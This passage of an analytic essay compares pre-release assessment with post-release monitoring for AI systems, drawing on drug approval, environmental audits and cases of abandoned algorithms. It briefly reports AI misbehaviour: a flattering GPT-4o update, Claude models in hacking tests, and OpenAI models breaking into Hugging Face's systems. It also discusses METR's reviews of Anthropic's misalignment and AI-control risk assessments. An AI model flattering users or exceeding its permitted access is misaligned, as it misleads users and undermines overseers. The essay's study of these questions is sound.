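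Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a much broader assessment published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument relies partly on its experience with earlier models, so it depends on how well those models were monitored. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The summary also reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had earlier missed, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

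METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

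If a model is judged safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that conclusion may not hold for the next model, and monitoring could detect a catastrophe too late to help.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions.

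For a second review, Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to control. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The two reviews cover different dangers, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access mattered. Selbst's argument about outside assessors suggests that it would matter a good deal.

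### Harms that years of use did not reveal

Monitoring found the faults in GPT-4o and Smart Check fairly quickly, but other harmful systems have run for years. Rotterdam had used a model since 2018 to select welfare recipients for investigation, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). Journalists tested it and found that a non-Dutch mother with money problems was among those most likely to receive a high risk score, especially if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model selected vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

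The Dutch national government used an algorithm to produce risk profiles for childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The affair became public in 2019 and led the government to resign in 2021.

The time to discovery varied enormously.

| System | Who discovered the problem | Time from first use or test |
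|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | 3 days |
| Smart Check | The city, with journalists finding the bias against parents | Months |
| Claude models in hacking tests | Anthropic | Up to 7 months |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Journalists | About 5 years |

Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o could notice the flattery. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam knew only about her own investigation, so she could not tell that the model gave people like her higher scores. Finding that out required comparing whole groups, which the city did not do. Rotterdam's case is therefore evidence of what happens without suitable monitoring, but little evidence of how well a city would do if it tracked results by group, as Amsterdam did.

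An assessment would probably have found the problem sooner in this case. Amsterdam's first test exposed a strong bias against migrants before the model had affected any applicants. The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias, so the test forced a redesign. Similarly, the bank Nubank's simulations caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them.

Amsterdam's assessment also exposed a fault in the process that Smart Check was meant to replace. To provide a comparison for the model, staff measured the caseworkers' own errors, which is rarely done, and found that caseworkers wrongly selected women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. When the city stopped the pilot and abandoned the model, it prevented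 the model's harms but returned to the caseworkers, so the older harms remained.

### Why successful assessments seldom become case studies

A fault that designers remove before release harms nobody and doesn't make the news, so a collection of well-known cases is very weak evidence of how often each method works.

Suppose 100 systems each have one serious fault. Assessors catch 70 of the faults before release, and the designers correct or abandon those systems. Monitoring finds 20 of the other 30, and nobody finds the last 10. A researcher who collects only problems discovered after release will have 20 cases, all of which assessment missed and monitoring found, even though assessment caught 70% of all the faults and monitoring caught 67% of the rest.

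Adding the few prevented failures that become public does not solve the problem. For example, assessment might find 70 faults that are corrected before release, and another 20 might be discovered in use. If 1 in 10 of the first group and 8 in 10 of the second become public, the researcher will count 7 and 16. Assessment will appear to have found 30% of the faults, when it found 78%.

Smart Check could easily have been one of the missing cases. Lighthouse requested the records in January 2023, while the city was still developing the model. If officials had abandoned the model after a test first showed bias in May 2022, there might have been no investigation and no published figures.

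The best-documented cases come from organisations that were willing to disclose their records. Amsterdam supplied its documents immediately, whereas Lighthouse had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own accounts. Organisations that measure harms and admit them are likely to discover problems sooner than those that do neither, so these cases probably make monitoring look faster than it usually is.

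Hindsight can make a problem look easier to catch in an assessment than it was. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic knew which exercise would have exposed the fault, but beforehand that exercise was one of a great many it could have run. A fairer standard is whether somebody had a good reason to run the test in advance. OpenAI did, since its guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its testers had doubts. So did hospitals that were about to rely on Epic's alerts. The city had much less reason to look for the reversed bias in Smart Check, because it had already tested for bias and seemed to have removed it.

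Researchers would have to follow every system from its first assessment, including those that never reach the public, to avoid these distortions. Public registers could help. The Dutch register lists systems in development and out of use as well as those in operation. But its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, still gives the favourable results from before the pilot and omits what the pilot found.

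## What drug approval and environmental assessment show

Drug approval and environmental assessment come closer than AI to having a study that would settle whether assessment or monitoring finds more of the harms. Companies and regulators in both fields have made predictions before approval for decades, and researchers can compare those predictions with what happened. They can study everything a regulator approved, not just the well-known failures. But the records leave out drugs that regulators refused and projects that developers abandoned, so some of the harms that assessment prevented are missing here too.

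### Drug risks that appeared after approval

A manufacturer must test a new drug on patients before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and public safety communications. Seventy-one drugs, or 32%, had at least one such event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications.

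The median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Small, short trials probably explain much of this delay. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 cases among the drug's first million users. One of the three withdrawn drugs, the psoriasis treatment Raptiva, increased the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

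Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. In these approvals, the FDA typically relies on an early sign of benefit, such as a smaller tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The rate was 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to the agency's deadline, and 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so a fast review is not necessarily a poor one. The FDA may be able to decide quickly when the evidence of safety is clear.

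Downing and colleagues suggested focusing monitoring on drugs with these risk factors, as Healio (2017) reported. An organisation could do the same with AI systems, for instance by most closely monitoring those it released on little evidence or just before a deadline.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, studied a larger group, the 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety action on 130 of them (23.2%). This group includes the drugs from the earlier study, so the finding is not independent confirmation.

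The study tested whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's monitoring powers had made a difference. The share of drugs with a safety action within five years was 20.7% before the law took effect and 14.4% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real fall could mean either better assessment or worse monitoring. Among drugs with an action in those five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. This suggests faster detection or response, although other changes over the same period may have contributed.

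Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach their first safety action. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports the researchers' explanation that safety problems are hard to detect when few patients take a drug. A product may therefore have no recorded safety problems because few people use it.

Two studies of cancer drugs show that these shares depend on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counts ordinary new label warnings, while *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports boxed warnings separately.

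| Drugs followed | Events counted | Share of drugs affected |
|---|---|---|
| 222 approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, new boxed warnings, safety communications | 32% |
| 560 approved 2001–2019 | The same | 23% |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69% |
| 37 targeted cancer drugs | New boxed warnings only | 38% |

Without the ordinary warnings, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs, or 23%, would have had an event.

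None of these percentages measures the share of a drug's risks that was found before approval. A drug with nine serious risks on its label at approval and one discovered later counts as affected, although the assessment found 90% of its known risks. The targeted cancer drugs allow a rough estimate of that share. They had an average of 0.65 boxed warnings at approval and 0.97 ten years later, so the original number was about two thirds of the later one. The share of later warnings that were already on the original labels is lower, because the FDA removed some of the original warnings in the meantime. This estimate also covers only the gravest risks of one class of drug.

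### Environmental predictions and what happened

Before a company builds a mine, dam or road, many governments require it to predict the effects in an environmental impact statement. *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996) compared 75 actual impacts of six projects in Western Australia with the developers' predictions. The developers had predicted 57% of the impacts accurately and 29% inaccurately, and had not expected the other 14%.

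The assessments identified 86% of the 75 impacts if inaccurate predictions count, and 57% if they do not. These figures measure completeness unusually directly, although some of the impacts were beneficial. In roughly 48 other cases, a predicted impact did not occur because managers had taken steps to prevent it. Counting each as another identified impact raises the 86% to just over 90%.

An inaccurate prediction can still be useful. The developers of one dam expected lampreys, which swim upstream to spawn, to get past the wall by crossing the land beside it. The wall's design prevented this, but the managers were watching for the problem, so they smoothed the wall and added a mesh to guide the fish.

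British assessments also seemed to miss few impacts. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions for 28 projects and found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand, a professional body for environmental practitioners, likewise says in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often get its size wrong.

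Six is best read as a minimum, though, because an auditor can find an unpredicted impact only if somebody noticed or measured it. A lack of data was one of the main reasons Wood and colleagues could not test 44% of the predictions. Assessors of dams and roads can also learn from many similar projects, which assessors of a new kind of AI product may not have.

### Accuracy and the direction of errors

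Wood and colleagues could test 488 of the 865 predictions, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. That is 44% of all 865. If every untested prediction had also been right, the figure would be 88%, so the overall accuracy rate depends heavily on the predictions they couldn't test.

Auditors in the United States checked 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements in the 1980s. They found few that were plainly wrong and even fewer unexpected impacts. But only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague.

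An Australian national audit, published in 1991, avoided this problem by selecting only predictions that gave a testable quantity. Their accuracy averaged 44% overall, 33% where the impact was worse than predicted, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. These averages imply that somewhat under half of the impacts were worse than predicted, so the developers were not consistently optimistic, but their errors were larger when they underestimated the damage.

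US mines provide stronger evidence that predictions are too optimistic. In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, Maest and Kuipers compared forecasts with results at 25 mines. At 19 of them (76%), mining had caused pollution above the relevant limits in surface water or groundwater. Measures to prevent pollution had failed at 16, and most of the impact statements had overestimated how well such measures would work. Maest and Kuipers chose the mines partly because records were easy to obtain, so the 76% may not apply to US mines in general, although the 25 had similar characteristics to a larger group of 71. The full report appears on the website of Earthworks, a campaign group, in *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements*.

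In these cases, an assessor could identify a harm correctly and still mislead the people who approved the mine by assuming that an untested safeguard would work. Canada's AI questionnaire carries a similar risk, because a department can lower its score with planned mitigations before anyone knows whether they work.

Assessors can also exaggerate benefits. Mining companies in British Columbia use forecasts of jobs and tax revenue to justify environmental damage. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) reports that these forecasts tend to be too high and that no government agency systematically checks them. CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis* reports that the province's mining association dismissed an earlier report by Collard and Dempsey as outdated. Amsterdam made a similar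 error when it expected its Smart Check model to choose cases better than caseworkers did.

### Writing predictions that people can check

An auditor cannot test the statement "the mine may affect water quality", because it gives no quantity, place or date and is consistent with clean water, slight pollution or a dead river. Assessors who make predictions this vague cannot learn from the outcome whether they were right.

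*Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024) recommends planning the checks while the assessment is still under way. Assessors should choose specific indicators, measure them before work begins, and set thresholds for each phase of the project. The guidance also assigns responsibility for collecting the results and for evaluating them.

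The benefits agency's assessors might write that its chatbot "could disadvantage claimants who are not fluent in English". A testable version would be "By 30 June 2027, the chatbot will misstate the rules in no more than 2% of conversations with these claimants." The agency would also have to specify how it will check this, for example by having caseworkers review 1,000 such conversations chosen at random.

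If the true error rate is 2%, the caseworkers should expect about 20 errors, but chance could easily produce 25. The agency should therefore decide in advance what result would count against the prediction. With a true rate of 2%, 30 or more errors would occur only about 2% of the time, so 30 would be a reasonable threshold.

Measuring an effect on people's lives usually requires a comparison as well. Morrison-Saunders and Arts mention the before-after-control-impact method, in which researchers measure an affected site and an unaffected one, both before and after the project. The estimated effect is the change at the affected site minus the change at the unaffected one. Suppose benefit applications fall by 8% at offices with the chatbot and by 5% at similar offices without it. The estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the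 same amount. To make this comparison, the agency would have to start measuring before launch and introduce the chatbot later at some offices.

OpenAI's deployment simulations meet much of this standard, but most entries in an impact assessment do not.

A strict rule that every prediction must be measurable might lead AI assessors to omit harms that they could not quantify. Environmental assessors have tended to give testable predictions for minor impacts and describe major ones only in general terms. Morrison-Saunders points out that an assessment could be accurate about many minor, reversible impacts and miss a single irreversible one. A sensible rule would require measurable predictions for the most serious harms where possible, and let assessors include concerns that nobody can yet measure.

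### How each field decides what counts as an impact

Even a precise prediction may concern the wrong thing. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are the measures that institutions agree to act on. What counts as an impact in each field depends on its laws, its experts and who has the power to demand changes.

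An environmental assessment may estimate how much a project will raise the level of pollutants in a river, but it usually does not measure the resulting illness, inedible crops or loss of a place to swim. Keeping a pollutant within its legal limit also does not guarantee safety. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural effects, so a forecast that lead would stay within the limit could have been accurate while children were still being harmed.

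A human rights assessment can have the same weakness. In 2018, a consulting firm assessed Facebook's role in the conflict in Myanmar. Its assessment followed the international guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya had to flee to Bangladesh. The assessment took place after they fled, so lack of foresight cannot explain the omission.

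The same problem can occur inside an AI system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether a child would be referred again or placed in foster care, which are records of what agencies do rather than direct measures of abuse. If agencies treated poor families more harshly, the algorithm could reproduce that pattern and still appear accurate.

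Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "assessor's regress". An organisation considers its assessment adequate if the assessment found the system's harms, but it knows what those harms are only from the assessment. They think the solution is for technical experts, other specialists and affected communities to agree on what to measure, and for an outside body to have the power to demand changes. Monitoring helps only if it goes beyond the assessment's categories. A team that tracks only the chatbot's error rate, because that is what the assessors listed, will not discover that claimants find its questions humiliating.

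This argument weakens the reassuring results from the environmental audits. Auditors who look only for the kinds of impact that the field recognises will find few surprises, however many other harms people suffer. Metcalf and colleagues give examples but do not estimate how many harms assessments leave out, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Indirect measures also have advantages. A pollution reading can reveal danger before anyone becomes ill, and an error rate is much easier to collect than a history of every claimant's finances. The benefits agency could keep measuring the error rate and follow a sample of claimants to see how many lost money after wrong answers. If few did, or if many lost money after correct answers, the agency would know the error rate was a poor guide to harm.

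### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike most AI assessors, drug assessors have controlled trials, a defined medical use and a product whose composition stays the same. Serious safety problems still emerged after approval in a quarter to a third of drugs. AI assessments may miss even more, since few include a controlled trial of the effects on people.

But AI testers can run a chatbot a million times and deliberately give it dangerous requests, while a drug company could never test a medicine on a million volunteers. An AI assessment might therefore do better than a drug trial at finding faults that are visible in a system's output, though it will probably do worse at finding effects on people's health, skills or income.

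Slow harms are also harder to trace when a system changes after release. Three quarters of the affected drugs in Downing and colleagues' study had their first safety event at least 2.5 years after approval. OpenAI released four GPT-5 models in about seven months. If harm from an AI product took as long to appear, its developer might have replaced the model several times by then, and researchers would struggle to establish which version was responsible. Open-ended uses create a similar problem, because a trial of a chatbot as a maths tutor provides little evidence about its safety as a source of medical advice.

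Software can keep a record of every use, whereas the FDA relies heavily on voluntary reports of side effects, which critics describe as incomplete and late, according to Scientific American. A provider can also withdraw software from its own servers within hours. OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-4o within three days. Recalls of AI medical devices often came within a year, although a recall is not the same measure as a drug's first safety event. But software logs seldom include what happened to the user afterwards, while a patient's medical records may contain both the prescription and the later illness.

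The deployer's task is more like environmental assessment than drug approval. The effects of a benefits chatbot depend on the claimants, the local rules and the staff who correct its mistakes, much as a dam's effects depend on its river. The provider is more like a drug company, because it supplies the same product to many customers. If those customers recorded the same indicators, researchers could test one prediction at hundreds of organisations within months, which is impossible for a dam built at a single site.

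## Whether findings lead to changes, and why urgency differs before and after release

Identifying a harm protects people only if someone then changes the system, restricts its use or decides not to release it. Organisations make most of these decisions privately, so there is less evidence about them than about how people find harms.

### What followed 107 assessments

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) describe carrying out 107 impact assessments with teams at a large audio-streaming company and interviewing eight employees about the process. The teams' systems recommended music and podcasts or managed subscriptions. Each team answered more than two dozen questions with help from a trained colleague, who also drew up a plan for dealing with any problems they found.

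The teams found specific ways their systems could treat people unfairly. One system created compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Fraud detection could end the subscriptions of genuine customers, and listeners in new markets could get poorer recommendations because the company had little data about them.

The study by Ashar and colleagues shows that assessments can lead to changes. Afterward, the company set up projects that improved its recommendations and search results, collected better data on its effects, and stopped using some data it did not need. It also added safeguards against promoting content unintentionally. But Ashar and colleagues do not report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or whether fewer people came to harm. They were also evaluating a process they had helped to run.

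The obstacles are clearer. Many teams lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the company recommended. They struggled to put problems they themselves had found ahead of other commitments, especially before the company made this work an official priority. Reorganisations had left some teams in charge of old systems they knew little about. Others relied on data from another team's system and could not persuade that team to fix a problem at its source.

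Many teams also had no threshold for action. When the form asked how large an unequal effect would have to be before they corrected it, they did not know. If a team without a threshold found that its recommendations were 8% less relevant in one country than elsewhere, nobody could say whether it had to act, so it could postpone the work indefinitely without breaking a rule.

### San José's camera pilot

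In San José, California, residents raised a serious concern during an assessment, but the city changed its plans only after a newspaper reported on them. In July 2023, the city council told staff to test whether object-detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. A city vehicle with cameras periodically drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish. They also trained it to recognise tents and vehicles that people were living in.

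In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe the assessment, which their research group conducted with the city's digital privacy office. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They asked what the software was for and whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that had forced people to live in their vehicles.

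While the assessment was still under way, The Guardian ran a front-page article that raised many of the same concerns. The public reaction was fierce. The city stopped looking for tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese conclude that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented community concerns. This case is less conclusive than it might seem, because the article appeared before the city had a finished assessment to act on. The city might have changed its plans without the article, though perhaps later. The assessment also seems to have influenced what the city did instead. City staff told the researchers that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the article's criticisms.

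### Why organisations abandon algorithms

San José changed a system and kept it, but other organisations have stopped using an algorithm altogether, and several research teams have collected such cases. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, most of them after deployment. Press coverage was often a turning point. Two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, for example, Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to halt a pilot to predict child maltreatment that it had been running for four years.

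Courts and regulators also forced organisations to abandon algorithms, but this took much longer, sometimes several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned.

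| Stage | Systems |
|---|---|
| During investigation or development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After introduction | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

Of the 31 systems that were already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and a government review or legal challenge helped end 18. But across all 61 cases, the most common factor was officials' doubt that the system worked, which contributed to 31 decisions. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to 13. Assessors who can show that a harmful system also performs badly may therefore have a better chance of stopping it.

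Public collections of AI incidents probably exaggerate how often organisations abandon systems only after release, because a cancelled prototype rarely makes the news. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) compared public cases with private ones. They found 91 abandoned systems in a public incident repository, of which 77 (85%) had already been deployed. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects, at least nine of which ended before deployment. Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, contributed to 11 of these 12 decisions, and ethical concerns to only 3.

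The survey is small, but it suggests that organisations drop projects early more often than public records show, and usually for reasons other than a predicted harm. Most respondents said their organisation had no specific process for deciding whether to build a system. Respondents also described five projects they thought their organisation should have dropped but did not. In one, the practitioner had warned that the system might invent facts, but the client still preferred to try AI first.

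### What organisations do after an incident

Abandonment is a rare response to harm. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the reported responses to 1,060 incidents. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement from the party responsible | 51% |
| Any reform | 28% |
| Any remedy | 15% |
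| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 4% |

In a check, the model's classification of actions matched human coders' 87% of the time, so the smallest figures are rough. They may also be too low, because news reports seldom mention repairs companies make quietly. Chappidi and Singh found a similar rate of abandonment, 91 of 2,109 entries, but they used the same repository, so their result is not independent confirmation.

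A broader definition of "response" gives a much higher figure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified responses for 6,893 of 9,705 entries in three databases, or 71%. They counted lawsuits, police action, promises and denials as well as repairs, and did not check whether anyone had carried out the actions. In the AI Incident Database, only 5.8% of new entries have a recorded response, and Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports tagged as responses did not meet the database's definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers. None of these figures measures how many harms anyone mitigated.

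Even when an organisation abandons an algorithm, it seldom repairs the damage. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions. They found no sign, for example, that employers had looked again at rejected job applications. UK exam boards were an exception. After protests, they replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, a settlement gave $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

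### Reasons for urgency before release

Changes are probably easiest before anyone relies on a system. A developer can redesign an unreleased product without interrupting a service, retraining a customer's staff or revisiting past decisions. This is mainly an argument, since none of these researchers measured how much easier early changes are. But Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could abandon stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms built into official procedures. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to replace them quickly, for instance by training human assessors. Collingridge's dilemma of control describes the same problem for whole technologies.

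Before release, an organisation can also decide not to introduce the system. Missouri announced its plans for a home-care algorithm in advance, which gave legal aid groups time to work with nurses and estimate its effects on 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations that gave early notice dropped the algorithm before it could harm anyone. The 18 bans and moratoria in Redden and colleagues' study show that refusal is a realistic option, although many of them concerned facial recognition, which some of the police forces may already have tried.

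The strongest reason for urgency is that some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. Reversible harms also deserve more urgency than they may seem to, because organisations rarely reopen past decisions. An assessor who rates a wrongly refused benefit as reversible assumes that somebody will find the claimant and pay them.

Before release, teams weigh these reasons against harm to people who are still hypothetical. The streaming company's teams asked for scenarios showing how bias could hurt users, and for a simulation to "get a real feel for impact", apparently because a list of possible harms did not feel real enough. Assessments can make people more concerned. In the classroom experiment, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent, but they did not have to decide whether to delay a product.

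Launch dates create pressure too. Ashar and colleagues report that product teams had to act quickly and often could not wait for researchers to develop a way of measuring or reducing a harm. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a missed launch is certain and visible, and somebody has to explain it, whereas a predicted harm may never occur. The study looked at a streaming company, so it does not show how strong the pressure is at companies that compete to release the most powerful models.

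### Reasons for urgency after release

Harms can seem more urgent after release because there are real people to help. Richards and colleagues describe a 2023 incident in which students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated and lawmakers called for new laws, although nobody had recovered the images. Richards and colleagues also cite a study in which students on a machine learning course felt more urgency about AI harms after working with a database of real incidents.

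However, companies don't always act when the victims are identifiable. The AI Incident Database contains 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, yet Richards and colleagues found that people harmed by large technology companies' own products had little power to hold those companies accountable. Organisations may get a stronger response than individuals when they are harmed. When Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month, but after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, it published a blog post and promised to improve. Richards and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because so few incidents had responses.

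The press, courts and regulators can force an organisation to act, as the cases of abandonment show. But their attention depends on how visible a harm is, and visibility is a poor guide to severity. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who did not know about them. Organisations can therefore respond more urgently to an embarrassing reply from a chatbot than to an algorithm that wrongly stops people's benefits.

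Users' dependence on the system, however, makes it harder to withdraw after release. If the benefits agency turned off its chatbot, claimants who could not get through by phone would lose their quickest source of advice. Keeping an alternative ready helps. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because it still had the previous version.

Organisations may also hesitate because of sunk costs, which they cannot recover whatever they decide. Such costs are no reason to keep a harmful system, but managers who approved the spending may not want to admit that they wasted the money. No measurements support this argument either, and there are counterexamples, such as Amsterdam, which abandoned Smart Check after spending roughly €535,000.

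### What a four-day delay costs

How much harm a delay causes depends on whether the system is in use. Suppose a chatbot sends 10 million replies a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That is 100 harmful replies a day, so taking four days to fix the fault allows about 400. If staff first take 30 days to notice the problem, the chatbot will have sent another 3,000 harmful replies before they start on the fix.

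Delaying the launch by four days to fix the same fault allows no harmful replies, but it postpones the benefit of 40 million replies. If an average reply is worth one cent to its user, the delay costs users $400,000. Fixing the fault first is therefore worthwhile if a harmful reply does more than $1,000 of damage on average.

More generally, let *b* be the average benefit of a reply, *r* the share of replies that are harmful, and *h* the damage from each harmful reply. Launching *t* days early, with *n* replies a day, produces benefits of *ntb* and damage of *ntrh*. Waiting is better if *rh* > *b*. The length of the delay and the number of users cancel out, provided the fix takes equally long either way. In the example, waiting is better only if a harmful reply does more than 100,000 times as much damage as an average reply does good.

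Often, though, users already have an older version, so a delay deprives them only of the improvement. If the new version is worth a tenth of a cent more per reply, waiting costs $40,000, and the threshold for damage falls from $1,000 to $100. A developer replacing one model with another therefore has a weaker case for rushing than one offering something entirely new.

Uncertainty about whether a fault exists strengthens the case for launching. If assessors think there is a 25% chance that it does, a four-day delay prevents an expected 100 harmful replies instead of 400, so the damage per reply must be four times as high to justify the delay. After release, monitoring staff may have confirmed the fault. Fixing it four days sooner can then seem much more urgent, even if the fault was there from the start.

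A calculation in money suits small, frequent harms better than deaths or violations of rights. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a gain of one cent each for 40 million users could outweigh a loss of $900 each for 400 claimants, but that would not make the loss acceptable to the claimants.

### Legal deadlines and powers to stop a release

The law can impose a reporting deadline after a serious incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they have established a link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets final deadlines for doing so. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most powerful AI models, has separate deadlines for "critical safety incidents", which are narrowly defined events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

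| Law | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
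| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |

These deadlines are for telling the authorities, and the harm may continue in the meantime. The chatbot in the example would send 1,500 harmful replies in 15 days. The EU Act also requires providers to investigate and take corrective action, and gives authorities seven days after a notification to take appropriate measures.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU deadlines have had little practical effect so far because legislators postponed the rules for many high-risk systems until at least December 2027 (National Law Review).

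Another part of the EU Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents without undue delay. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

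Authorities have weaker powers before release than after it. Under the EU Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will check their own compliance before marketing them. Deployers that carry out a fundamental rights assessment must notify an authority of the results, but they do not have to wait for its approval. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new model by the time they release it, but no authority has to approve the release.

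Some rules allow the authorities to stop a system before it is used. In Canada, a federal department needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to operate an automated decision system at Level IV, the highest impact level. The FDA has a similar power over new medicines.

Legislators can also ban a category of system outright, but only if they have already thought of the use. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes two EU bans that began on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may market or use such systems, so regulators do not have to wait for an incident. Johnson and colleagues found that a clear ban takes far less time than a court case under existing law.

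### What makes a finding binding

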